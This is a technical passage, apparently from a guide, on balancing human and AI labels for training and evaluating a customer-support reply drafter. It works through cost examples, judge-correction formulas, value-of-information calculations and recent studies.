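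A more serious problem is that the human and synthetic datasets differ in their text as well as their labels. The human summary data date from 2020, and much newer models wrote the synthetic responses. Training began by imitating the preferred responses, so a model trained on human data could do worse simply because those responses were worse. The dataset sizes support this explanation. For summaries, $200 bought about 10,300 synthetic pairs, nearly the same number as in the $13,000 human set, so the synthetic pairs were better on average as well as cheaper.

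The datasets' age doesn't explain everything, since the best human dataset for helpfulness, HelpSteer3, is from 2025. The worst, SHP, uses votes on Reddit comments as preferences, and every model trained on it performed worse than before the training. Stricter filtering didn't fix this. Reddit users also vote for jokes and for comments that appear near the top, so their votes have the same weakness as eBay's star ratings.

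### People and GPT-5.2 label the same comments

To compare people with AI models as labellers, a developer has to give both the same items. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* with German comments on the TikTok accounts of six political parties. To decide whether each comment was hostile to immigrants, six crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions, first whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed them negatively.

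The researchers trained four small text classifiers on 3,800 comments labelled by people, on the same comments labelled by GPT-5.2, and on 24,774 comments labelled by GPT-5.2. They tested every classifier on comments that several people had labelled. The scores below are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives hostile and harmless comments equal weight.

| Classifier | People, 3,800 labels | GPT-5.2, 3,800 labels | GPT-5.2, 24,774 labels |
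|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |

With the same comments, the classifiers did about equally well on either source of labels, except ModernGBERT, which did better with GPT-5.2's. With the larger set, three of the four classifiers did better with GPT-5.2's labels. That set cost about $28 to label, and Hakimi and colleagues put the cost of the human training labels at $316.

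The $316 is probably too high, because it splits the $416 evenly across all 5,000 comments, although the test comments had three to six labels each and the training comments only one. Dividing $416 by all 8,150 individual judgements gives about 5 cents each, or $194 for the training labels. The other $222 went on the test set, which a developer who trains on AI labels still has to pay for. The AI training labels would cost about a seventh as much as the human ones, but the total bill would fall by only 40%, from $416 to about $250.

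The wording of the task also mattered. Classifiers trained on 3,800 of GPT-5.2's labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower when the model decided in a single step whether a comment was hostile. The single question led it to flag comments that merely combined immigration with negative language. People had the same difficulty in a pilot, and their agreement was very low until the researchers split the question in two.

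AI labels also changed the kind of mistakes the classifiers made. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on the large set of GPT-5.2 labels. A moderation team that sends only low-confidence comments to a person will therefore catch fewer of the errors made by classifiers trained on the GPT-5.2 labels. All the AI labellers, including the open-weight model Qwen3.5, also over-flagged comments about border control, at rates 45 to 63 percentage points higher than people did.

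### Using a few human checks to guide millions of labels

Human answers can do more than fill a share of the training set. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues used them to find out where a reward model was failing and to show AI judges how to label similar cases. Their first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million comparisons:

1. People carefully check a set of comparisons, which becomes the gold set.
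2. AI judges label a larger set, and a reward model trains on those labels.
3. The developer tests the reward model on the gold set and looks for comparisons that it gets wrong or is unsure about.
4. For each of these, a search finds up to eight similar comparisons in a pool of unchecked data. The less probability the model gave to the right answer, the more the search retrieves.
5. AI judges label the new comparisons, with similar human-checked examples in their instructions.

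The second stage used no new human answers. It kept an uncurated comparison if the current reward model agreed with its existing label, and sent most of the rest back to the AI judges. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked data, also tested whether labels were correct. Of the 40 million comparisons, 26 million were kept.

At the annotators' reported pace, people would have checked roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs over the nine months, less than 0.5% of the final set. They contributed much more than that share suggests. In a test of the first round, filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Giving the AI judges similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with AI judging without them.

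The two studies had different starting points, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of the Georgia Tech one. Banerjee and colleagues began with untrained base models, which had easy things to learn. Liu and colleagues began with a reward model already trained on 80,000 good comparisons, so it may have had little left to learn from the AI judges. Cheap labels can produce most of the improvement in a model, and the rest may depend on answers the AI judges get wrong.

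Those human answers have to be careful. When annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, their work added 0.4 points, which could be chance because the subsets used for the comparison differed by up to 0.6. Giving them notes on what a good answer to each request needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines, code execution and AI assistants raised it to 3.2. For the reply drafter, 200 comparisons checked against the refund policy may help more than 2,000 quick ones, which an AI judge could probably supply just as well.

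### Which comparisons should go to people

Liu and colleagues looked for cases similar to known errors. HyPER, a method that Miranda and colleagues describe in *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), instead learns from experiments which comparisons are worth sending to people. It needs a starting set that both people and an AI model have labelled, and then works roughly like this:

1. Make many versions of the training set, each with a different selection of comparisons labelled by people and the rest by AI.
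2. Train a reward model on each version and measure how well it does.
3. Fit a simple model that predicts this performance from the features of the comparisons that went to people, such as the subject, the complexity of the request and how similar the responses are.
4. For new data, try many ways of dividing the comparisons and choose the one with the best predicted performance.

The method doesn't assume that people should label the hardest cases. Miranda and colleagues found that human labels helped most on requests of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. This is probably because an AI model judges simple requests well enough, and people may be no more reliable than the model on very difficult ones. The drawback is the starting cost, since the developer has to pay for some human labels that turn out to be unnecessary and train many reward models. That makes sense for a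 company planning to collect 100,000 comparisons, but hardly for one planning to collect 1,000.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, also divide comparisons between people and AI, but they predict the error in each AI label directly. A small model estimates the probability p that a particular person will prefer response A. Three stronger models make the same estimate, and their average is μ. The expected error of the small model's label is then:

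```
estimated error = μ × (1 − p)² + (1 − μ) × p²
```

If p is 0.5, the estimated error is 0.25 whatever the stronger models predict. If p is 0.9, the estimated error is 0.09 when μ is also 0.9 but 0.57 when μ is 0.3, so the method sends the comparison with μ at 0.3 to people first. This can catch confident mistakes that selecting only uncertain cases would miss. It won't catch mistakes that the stronger models share. A developer who can afford to run those models on everything might instead use their predictions as the AI labels.

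### Whose preferences the money serves

AI labels are more accurate for some people than for others. If the developer sends people only the comparisons with the largest errors, most of the improvement could go to customers whose preferences the AI already predicts fairly well. Ding and colleagues let the developer set two priorities, which change the value of each question roughly as follows:

```
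value = estimated error × group weight × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)
```

Current accuracy is how well the labels collected so far represent that person, on a scale from 0 to 1. The group weight favours people the developer has chosen in advance, such as customers with disabilities. ρ controls how much extra attention goes to people who are currently poorly represented, with a value of 1 meaning none. When ρ is −5, a question about someone with a current accuracy of 0.77 counts about 1.8 times as much as an equally useful question about someone at 0.90.

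Ding and colleagues tested the method on simulated people from several world regions, with human answers for 20% of the comparisons. For the African set, average label accuracy rose from 81.9% with AI labels alone to 85.5% when the comparisons for people to answer were picked at random, and to 90.4% when the method chose them. Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the population and setting ρ to −5 raised that group's accuracy from 90.4% to 94.4% and lowered the overall average by only 0.1 points. Doubling the weight without the adjustment from ρ sent more than a third of all questions to that tenth.

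They then trained language models on the labels. The method recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of correct labels would have given over AI labels alone. The best competing method recovered 50% to 59%.

The two priorities made little difference at this stage. Varying them in two regions changed the trained models' accuracy for the people in the training data by at most 0.13 percentage points on any measure, while choosing good questions instead of random ones raised accuracy by at least 0.37 points. The evidence that the method saves human labels is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can direct the benefit to a particular group. The preferences were also synthetic, and real customers may differ from one another in ways no simulation includes.

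### Correcting an AI judge's score

A developer also needs human answers to measure how good the drafter is. An AI judge can assess every draft, but the share it approves may differ from the share that is acceptable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of acceptable drafts it approves, and its specificity, which is the share of unacceptable drafts it rejects.

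```
true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

Suppose a third of drafts are acceptable, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge approves 90% of the acceptable drafts and 30% of the rest, which is 50% of all drafts. The formula recovers the true share of acceptable drafts from that 50%, since (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) is one third.

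The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from drafts that people have also labelled, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. If T is the true rate and J the judged rate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

```
variance = [ J(1 − J)/n
           + (1 − T)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m0
           + T² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m1 ]
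           / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²
```

The judge assesses n drafts, and people label m0 unacceptable and m1 acceptable ones. With unlimited judged drafts, the first term of the variance disappears, and 100 human labels of each kind give a variance of 0.00287 for this judge. If the developer ignored the judge and had people label 200 randomly chosen drafts, the variance would be T(1 − T)/200, or 0.00111. Using the judge therefore makes the variance about 2.6 times as large, even when it assesses a million drafts.

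If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the corrected variance is 0.00033, about 3.4 times smaller than with human labels alone. An equal split between acceptable and unacceptable drafts is not the best choice. A random 200 drafts would include about 133 unacceptable and 67 acceptable ones, and the corrected variance would then be 2.1 times larger than with human labels alone in the first case and 3.8 times smaller in the second. Lee and colleagues give a rule for choosing the split after a small pilot.

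When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the labelled drafts are a random sample, the correction can beat human labels alone only if both are above about 0.854. That level is enough only when half the drafts are acceptable. The required level rises as the drafter improves, reaching about 0.96 when 95% of drafts are acceptable.

Lee and colleagues estimated both figures for seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot replies. None was accurate enough to beat using human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Newer judges may do better on both benchmarks, but a developer has to measure this on their own task.

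A single pair of figures can also hide a bias, such as one toward long drafts. A judge with this bias may have high sensitivity for long drafts and low sensitivity for short ones, so the correction will go wrong if the policy starts to write longer drafts. One solution is to estimate the figures separately for each length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that a judge's comparisons alone can't reveal such a bias, because they look the same whether long drafts are better or the judge merely favors them. The developer also needs some trusted labels, or pairs with the same content in short and long form. Among the fifteen judges tested, the bias was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones.

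### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines human and automatic labels differently. The developer takes the judge's approval rate on a large set of drafts and adds the human approval rate minus the judge's on a small random sample. If the judge approves 50% of 100,000 drafts, but on 200 of them it approves 51% and people approve 35%, the estimate is 50% minus 16 points, or 34%. A later version multiplies the judge's scores by a constant, chosen so that a poor judge has little influence. With that constant and many judged drafts, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between human and judge scores, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) extends the method to comparing two systems, where the saving depends on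 the correlation between the human and automatic score differences on the same inputs.

The table shows each method's results with the two example judges, assuming 200 human labels and a true rate of one third. Margins of error are at the 95% level.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 17 points too high | 2 points too high |
| Human labels alone | ± 6.5 points | ± 6.5 points |
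| Lee's correction, 100 labels of each kind | ± 10.5 points | ± 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, random sample | ± 5.4 points | ± 3.0 points |

Prediction-powered inference gives the smaller margin in both columns, but it requires the human-labeled sample to have the same mix of drafts as the rest. Suppose the developer collected the labels when half the drafts were acceptable and the first judge approved 60%. The average difference was then −10 points, which the basic version of the method adds to the judge's approval rate. If harder messages later cut the true rate to a third, the judge would approve 50% and the method would report 40%. Lee's correction would report the correct 33% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

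A judge's error rates may change if the policy trains against it, since over-optimisation lowers the judge's specificity. The developer should collect new human labels after training, and preferably use a different judge for measurement.

### A limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge that is no more accurate than the model it assesses can at best double the value of the human labels. However many drafts it assesses, no unbiased method can turn 200 human labels into the equivalent of more than 400. The proof assumes that:

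- each output is either right or wrong, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict (a slightly weaker result holds for graded scores)
- human labels are correct and come from a random sample
- the developer wants an unbiased estimate of the model's average score

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and the judge's verdicts are correct 80% of the time. Even if the judge never approves a wrong output, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is only 0.375, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate as precise as 320 human labels alone. If the judge is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong outputs, the same combination is only as precise as about 272 human labels.

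The judge with 0.95 for both figures saved 79% of the labels because it was far more accurate than the drafter, which was right only a third of the time. In experiments on exam questions and chatbot replies, Dorner and colleagues saved more than half of the labels only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit therefore matters most to a company testing its newest model. It may not apply when checking an answer is easier than producing it, since a judge that runs a program's tests can be more accurate than the model that wrote the program.

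Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with a high agreement rate can still rank models unfairly. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without human labels to correct these errors, the developer could be sure of the ranking only if the models' true scores differed by more than 30 points.

### Checking that failures are rare

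Sometimes the developer only needs to know that a failure rate is low enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the correction to this question. Suppose the drafter may go live only if fewer than 5% of its drafts contain a false promise. The judge catches 90% of false promises and wrongly flags 10% of good drafts. At a true failure rate of exactly 5%, it would flag 0.10 + (0.90 − 0.10) × 0.05, or 14% of drafts. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly and had enough judged drafts, the drafter would pass whenever the flagged share was clearly below 14%. A drafter with a true failure rate of 4% would pass, because the judge would flag 13.2% of its drafts.

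In practice, the judge's error rates are estimated from human labels. If 200 labelled drafts include 10 false promises, keeping the risk of approving an unsafe drafter at 5% requires lowering the limit on the share of drafts flagged from 14% to about 10.5%. The judge would flag 10% of drafts even if none contained a false promise, so a drafter with a true failure rate of about 0.6% would have only an even chance of passing.

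If staff labelled 200 new drafts without the judge, the drafter would pass if they found no more than four false promises. A drafter with a failure rate of about 2.3% would have an even chance of passing. For this judge and this limit, the developer should spend the 200 labels on checking drafts directly.

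## When one more human answer is worth its cost

The value of information is the expected result of deciding after an answer, minus the expected result of deciding now:

```
value of an answer = expected result after hearing it − expected result without it
```

If the developer would release the new reply drafter whatever a support agent said about it, the agent's answer is worth nothing.

Ronald Howard set out this idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984). He pointed out that the number of bits in a piece of news depends only on probabilities. If losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same number of bits. A developer can therefore use bits per second to compare ways of asking a question, but not to decide whether the question is worth asking.

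Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. With his figures scaled to dollars, the company's own cost could be anything up to $96,000 and the lowest rival bid anything up to $192,000, with all amounts equally likely. The best bid is $120,000, which earns $27,000 on average. Knowing its own cost in advance would add only $1,000 to that average. Knowing the lowest rival bid would add $27,000, because the company could bid just below it, or stay out if it was too low. These are the values of perfect information, so a study of the company's cost could be worth at most $1,000 and a study of the rival bid at most $27,000.

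### Choosing between two versions

Suppose two versions of the drafter look equally good, but one is worth $1,000 more than the other. A developer who picks one without buying any answers gets, on average, $500 more than the worse version is worth. Staff can compare the versions at $30 an answer, and each answer is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows what happens if the developer buys a fixed number of answers and follows the majority, tossing a coin for ties.

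| Answers | Chance of picking the better version | Gain over deciding now | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | $250 | $30 | $220 |
| 2 | 75% | $250 | $60 | $190 |
| 3 | 84% | $344 | $90 | $254 |
| 5 | 90% | $396 | $150 | $246 |
| 7 | 93% | $429 | $210 | $219 |

The second answer adds nothing. If it agrees with the first, the developer makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the developer has to guess. Going from one answer to three adds about $94 in value and costs $60. Going from three to five adds only about $53 for another $60, so the developer should stop at three. A perfect answer would be worth $500, so buying 17 or more answers at $30 each would always cost more than it could return.

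### Stopping when answers agree

The developer can ask one person at a time and stop if the first two agree, because a third answer can't change the majority. The first two agree 62.5% of the time, so this takes 2.4 answers on average and costs about $71 instead of $90, with the same choices.

An even better rule is to keep asking until one version leads by two answers. It picks the better version 90% of the time and needs 3.2 answers on average, for a net gain of $304. A developer who looked only one answer ahead would stop after the first, because the next one seems worthless, for a net gain of $220.

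Adaptive stopping has also reduced the number of answers needed on real data. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) compared asking a fixed number of people about each item with stopping once confidence in the label is high enough. On a dataset of weather-related sentiment, the fixed method needed 12 people per item to reach 88% accuracy, while the adaptive method needed 6 on average. Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz earlier used predictive models to guide the hiring of workers for Galaxy Zoo, a project that classifies objects in space, in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*.

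Early stopping requires asking people one at a time, which takes longer than asking them all at once. The delay matters if each answer takes a day to arrive. People who share a bias will also agree quickly, so the rule will stop soonest on some of the items they get wrong.

### When an answer trains a proxy

An answer that trains a proxy can improve every decision the proxy makes afterwards, whereas the choice between two versions happens only once. The training answer may therefore be worth buying even if it improves each decision very little.

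Suppose the drafter writes two drafts for each of 2,000 messages a day, and a proxy picks which one staff see. Seeing the better draft saves a minute of editing, worth 20 cents at $12 an hour. If another 1,000 comparisons raise the proxy's accuracy from 80% to 81%, it makes 20 more correct picks a day, which saves $4. At 10 seconds each, the comparisons cost about $33, which the developer recovers in just over eight days. At 5 minutes each, they cost $1,000, which takes 250 days to recover. A team with 200 messages a day would need ten times as long in either case.

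The benefit may not last that long. If it shrinks by a constant share each day, its total value is:

```
total value = value on the first day / share lost per day
```

If $4 a day shrinks by 2% each day, it adds up to $200. The quick comparisons are still worth well over what they cost, but the slow ones never earn back their cost. A new refund policy could make some answers worthless overnight, and training the model that writes the drafts can do the same more gradually, as its drafts become less like the ones staff judged. Christiano's essay on Arbital contrasts this with image classification, where developers can collect labels once and use them to train many models.

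Each batch of answers will probably help less than the last. If the next 1,000 comparisons add only half a point of accuracy, they are worth $100 at the same rate of loss.

### Paying to see the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system sees a reward after every action. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a 2016 workshop, the system chooses an action at each step and decides whether to incur a fixed cost to see the reward. The reward counts towards the total whether or not the system sees it.

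In the simplest case, the system chooses repeatedly among several options with fixed average rewards. The best plan is to collect human answers for a while and then stop for good. If another answer isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later, because the system will have no new information and less time to use what it learns.

Krueger and colleagues warn that a system that values only the next answer will stop too early, as in the example with two versions. Their alternative rule estimates how many answers in a row would bring the second-best option level with the best. The system pays for another answer if all those answers together would cost less than the expected loss from committing now, multiplied by an adjustable constant. With a constant of 1, the system would keep comparing the two drafters until one led by three, for a net gain of $297 out of a possible $304.

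In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the rule never quite beat the best alternative at either of two prices, but it was more reliable across both. Some alternatives did badly at times because they ignored the price.

For tasks with several steps, they suggest a formula for how often to ask about each action:

```
requests = k × attempts remaining × value of knowing, per attempt / cost of a request
```

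The constant k controls how readily the system asks. Suppose that knowing whether customers want an apology would add 1 cent of value to each reply, and each request costs $30. With k at 1, the system should ask 20 times if it has 60,000 replies left to write, and twice if it has 6,000. Knowing whether customers like a legal notice is worth nothing if every reply must include it.

The formula worked well in a small simulated world where many steps were unavoidable. In a simple chain of ten steps, it led the agent to ask too often, and methods that simulated different quotas of questions did better. Never asking did remarkably well in the chain when the penalty for asking was high. Krueger and colleagues say these experiments are not a rigorous evaluation.

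Schulze and Evans (2018) continued this work in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. They give the example of a medical trial in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each extra patient. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost equally good, and at some point another evaluation can't be worth the money. Standard exploration methods can't find that point. Several of them plan as if a guess about the rewards were true, which leaves no reason to pay to see the rewards, so they can go through an entire task without requesting any feedback.

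Their own method, BAMCP++, simulates possible futures, including how the system would use the answers. On 25 small random tasks, it scored 60.2 on average after deductions for its questions. A fixed quota of questions for each action scored 55.7, and a version of the 2016 rule scored 48.5. On a larger task with 50 attempts, the fixed quota scored 42.9 and BAMCP++ scored 32.9, because BAMCP++ could not simulate enough of the possible futures. A developer should therefore try a fixed quota before building anything more complicated.

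### Asking when the policy is uncertain

*Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (Seraj, Meng and Sylvain, 2025) uses a simpler trigger. In a contextual bandit, the system sees a situation, chooses an action and learns only how good that action was. The system asks an expert whenever the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible actions, exceeds a threshold. For a choice between paying and refusing a refund, a threshold of 0.5 bits would mean asking unless one option had a probability above about 89%.

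In one version, the system takes the action the expert recommends; in the other, it loses some reward if it chooses an action the expert wouldn't have recommended. The researchers tested both on three public datasets, with simulated experts of varying accuracy. The system did better than two existing methods, including TAMER, while consulting the expert on fewer than 30% of training steps. But they tuned the threshold for each dataset and reported the results for the best level of expert accuracy, which favours their method.

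More accurate experts didn't always help. In one test with penalties, the reward the system missed rose from 101 with an expert who was right 20% of the time to 140 with one who was right 80% of the time. Seraj and colleagues suggest that poor advice made the system try more actions. If so, the developer could get the same benefit by adding random actions instead of paying an expert.

Uncertainty is also a poor guide to the value of an answer. When a drafter can't decide between "Hello" and "Hi", the answer is worth almost nothing. If it is 95% sure a customer is owed a refund, and a mistake either way would cost $2,000, the expected loss is $100, but the drafter doesn't ask because the entropy is below the threshold.

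Whether the drafter should ask depends on who would answer. A manager who is right 99% of the time would cut the expected loss to $20, so that answer is worth $80. An answer from an agent who is right 75% of the time is worth nothing here, because even if the agent disagreed, the drafter should still think the refund was 86% likely to be due.

### Confident mistakes

All these methods use the system's own probability estimates to decide when to ask, so they can fail when the system is confident and wrong. Suppose the drafter is 99% sure about a type of $2,000 refund but is wrong 20% of the time. It estimates that a perfect answer would be worth $20, so it won't pay $30 for one, though the answer would be worth $400. The entropy rule wouldn't trigger a question either. In active reinforcement learning, a system that stops asking after a run of misleading answers gets no further answers that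 could correct its mistake.

The developer can reduce this risk by having staff check some decisions at random, however confident the system is. If 2% of its confident decisions are wrong, a random sample of 200 of them has a 98% chance of including at least one error.

### Asking first or waiting for a correction

Language models can also estimate the value of a question before asking a user. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the model list what the user might want and the possible answers to each question, then estimate how much those answers would improve its choice. The model asks the question with the largest estimated improvement if that improvement exceeds the cost to the user. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives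 included confidence thresholds, which the researchers had to set separately for each task and cost.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user will correct a mistake without being asked, as happens with the reply drafter. Suppose an agent takes 20 seconds to answer a question and 60 to fix a wrong draft. If the drafter's first guess is right 70% of the time, corrections take an average of 18 seconds per draft, so it should write the draft without asking. Asking is better only when the chance of a wrong guess is above one in three.

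When simulated users could correct answers to ambiguous questions, the new method asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections. When users couldn't make corrections, two methods based on uncertainty were about as accurate as the new one, with one slightly more accurate, but they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions with GPT-5.4-mini. Giving the model more time to reason produced less accurate answers than the new method did, and the model asked very few questions at the higher reasoning settings.

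These results come mainly from simulated users. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. The assumed cost of a user's time matters too. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 could question either a supervisor or an executive whose time was more expensive. With the executive, it gained more from each question, but its score for completing parts of the task fell from 64.9% to 56%.

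### A pilot study

The developer can get real numbers for these calculations from a small pilot. Suppose five support agents each judge 600 pairs of drafts, at a minute a pair, and spend another hour looking for bad drafts. The pilot takes 55 hours of work and costs $660 at $12 an hour.

The pilot also buys information. If two designs look equally good and the better one would save $10,000, a perfect pilot would be worth $5,000, so spending $660 on the pilot is probably reasonable. If the better one would save only $1,000, even a perfect pilot would be worth just $500, and the developer should run a smaller one or none.

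| Measurement | What staff do | What the result can change |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | Judge every pair with a timer running | The price of an answer, and so how many to buy |
| Self-agreement | Judge 30 pairs each again a week later | Whether to reword the question before buying more |
| Agreement between people | All judge the same 300 pairs | Whether to collect more votes or allow for different tastes |
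| Detection of planted errors | All judge 30 pairs in which one draft has a known fault | Who should supply the answers |
| Yield of user-chosen examples | Search for bad drafts for an hour each | How to divide time between searching and judging random drafts |
| Proxy's accuracy on held-out pairs | Judge 240 more pairs each, for training | Whether to buy more labels |

The timer should record seconds, because the number of actions can be a poor guide to the time spent. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which people corrected a system's work with up to four clicks per round. Rounds with four clicks took less time than rounds with three, and even deciding not to click took about four seconds. A lower price can justify more answers. In the example with two versions, five answers become better than three if the price falls from $30 to $20.

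How often people repeat their own choices gives a rough estimate of how reliable their answers are. If staff make the same choice only 52% of the time when asked again, each answer matches their settled view about 60% of the time. In the two-version example, an answer with 60% accuracy is worth $100. At $30 per answer, buying three is worse than buying one, so the developer would do better to improve the question.

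Extra votes are worth buying if staff agree with one another about as often as they repeat their own choices. If they repeat 90% of their choices but agree with colleagues on only 65%, the difference is probably due to taste, and the developer should spend the money on adapting the drafter to each agent.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) examined how many people should judge each item. Starting with 100 people's labels per item, the researchers trained models on labels from random groups of 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 people and measured how much of the full improvement each group size achieved. In the pilot, the developer can check how often the majority of three agents matches the majority of all five. If it nearly always does, paying for five votes is wasteful.

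The planted errors might include a wrong refund deadline or an invented discount. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes using verified answers in this way to estimate each person's accuracy and sending items to an expert when less qualified workers disagree. If one agent catches 27 of the 30 errors and the others catch about 15 each, that agent should check refunds. If all five miss most of the errors, the developer needs a specialist or a check against the written policy.

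For user-chosen examples, the developer should count only faults that the proxy missed, and count each one once. Suppose 1 random draft in 50 has such a fault and each draft takes a minute to read. Random checking then takes 50 minutes on average to find a fault. If five hours of searching turn up 30 different faults, or one every 10 minutes, the staff should spend more of their time searching. If the same five hours turn up only three, searching takes 100 minutes per fault and random checking is quicker.

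The developer trains the proxy on 150, 300, 600 and then all 1,200 training pairs, and tests each version on the 300 pairs that everyone judged. Accuracy of 63%, 68%, 72% and 75% would suggest that doubling the labels again might add 2 or 3 points. At 20 cents a label, 1,200 more would cost $240. If each point saves $4 a day, a 2-point improvement would pay for them in 30 days. If accuracy were instead 70%, 74%, 75% and 75%, that would suggest that more labels of the same kind wouldn't be worth the cost. With 300 test pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the developer should look at the whole curve and not just the last step.

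Once the drafter is in use, the share of each draft that staff change can serve as a cheaper signal. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes nine rounds in which an annotator corrected a program's grammatical analysis of medieval Latin. The share of words needing correction levelled off after the fourth round, at about the same point as the program's measured accuracy, and the time spent on each sentence followed a similar pattern. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, in a single project, but they recommend either measure to teams that lack the resources for a separate test set. For the reply drafter, the correction rate would also level off if staff had stopped reading carefully, so the developer should keep planting a few errors among the drafts.
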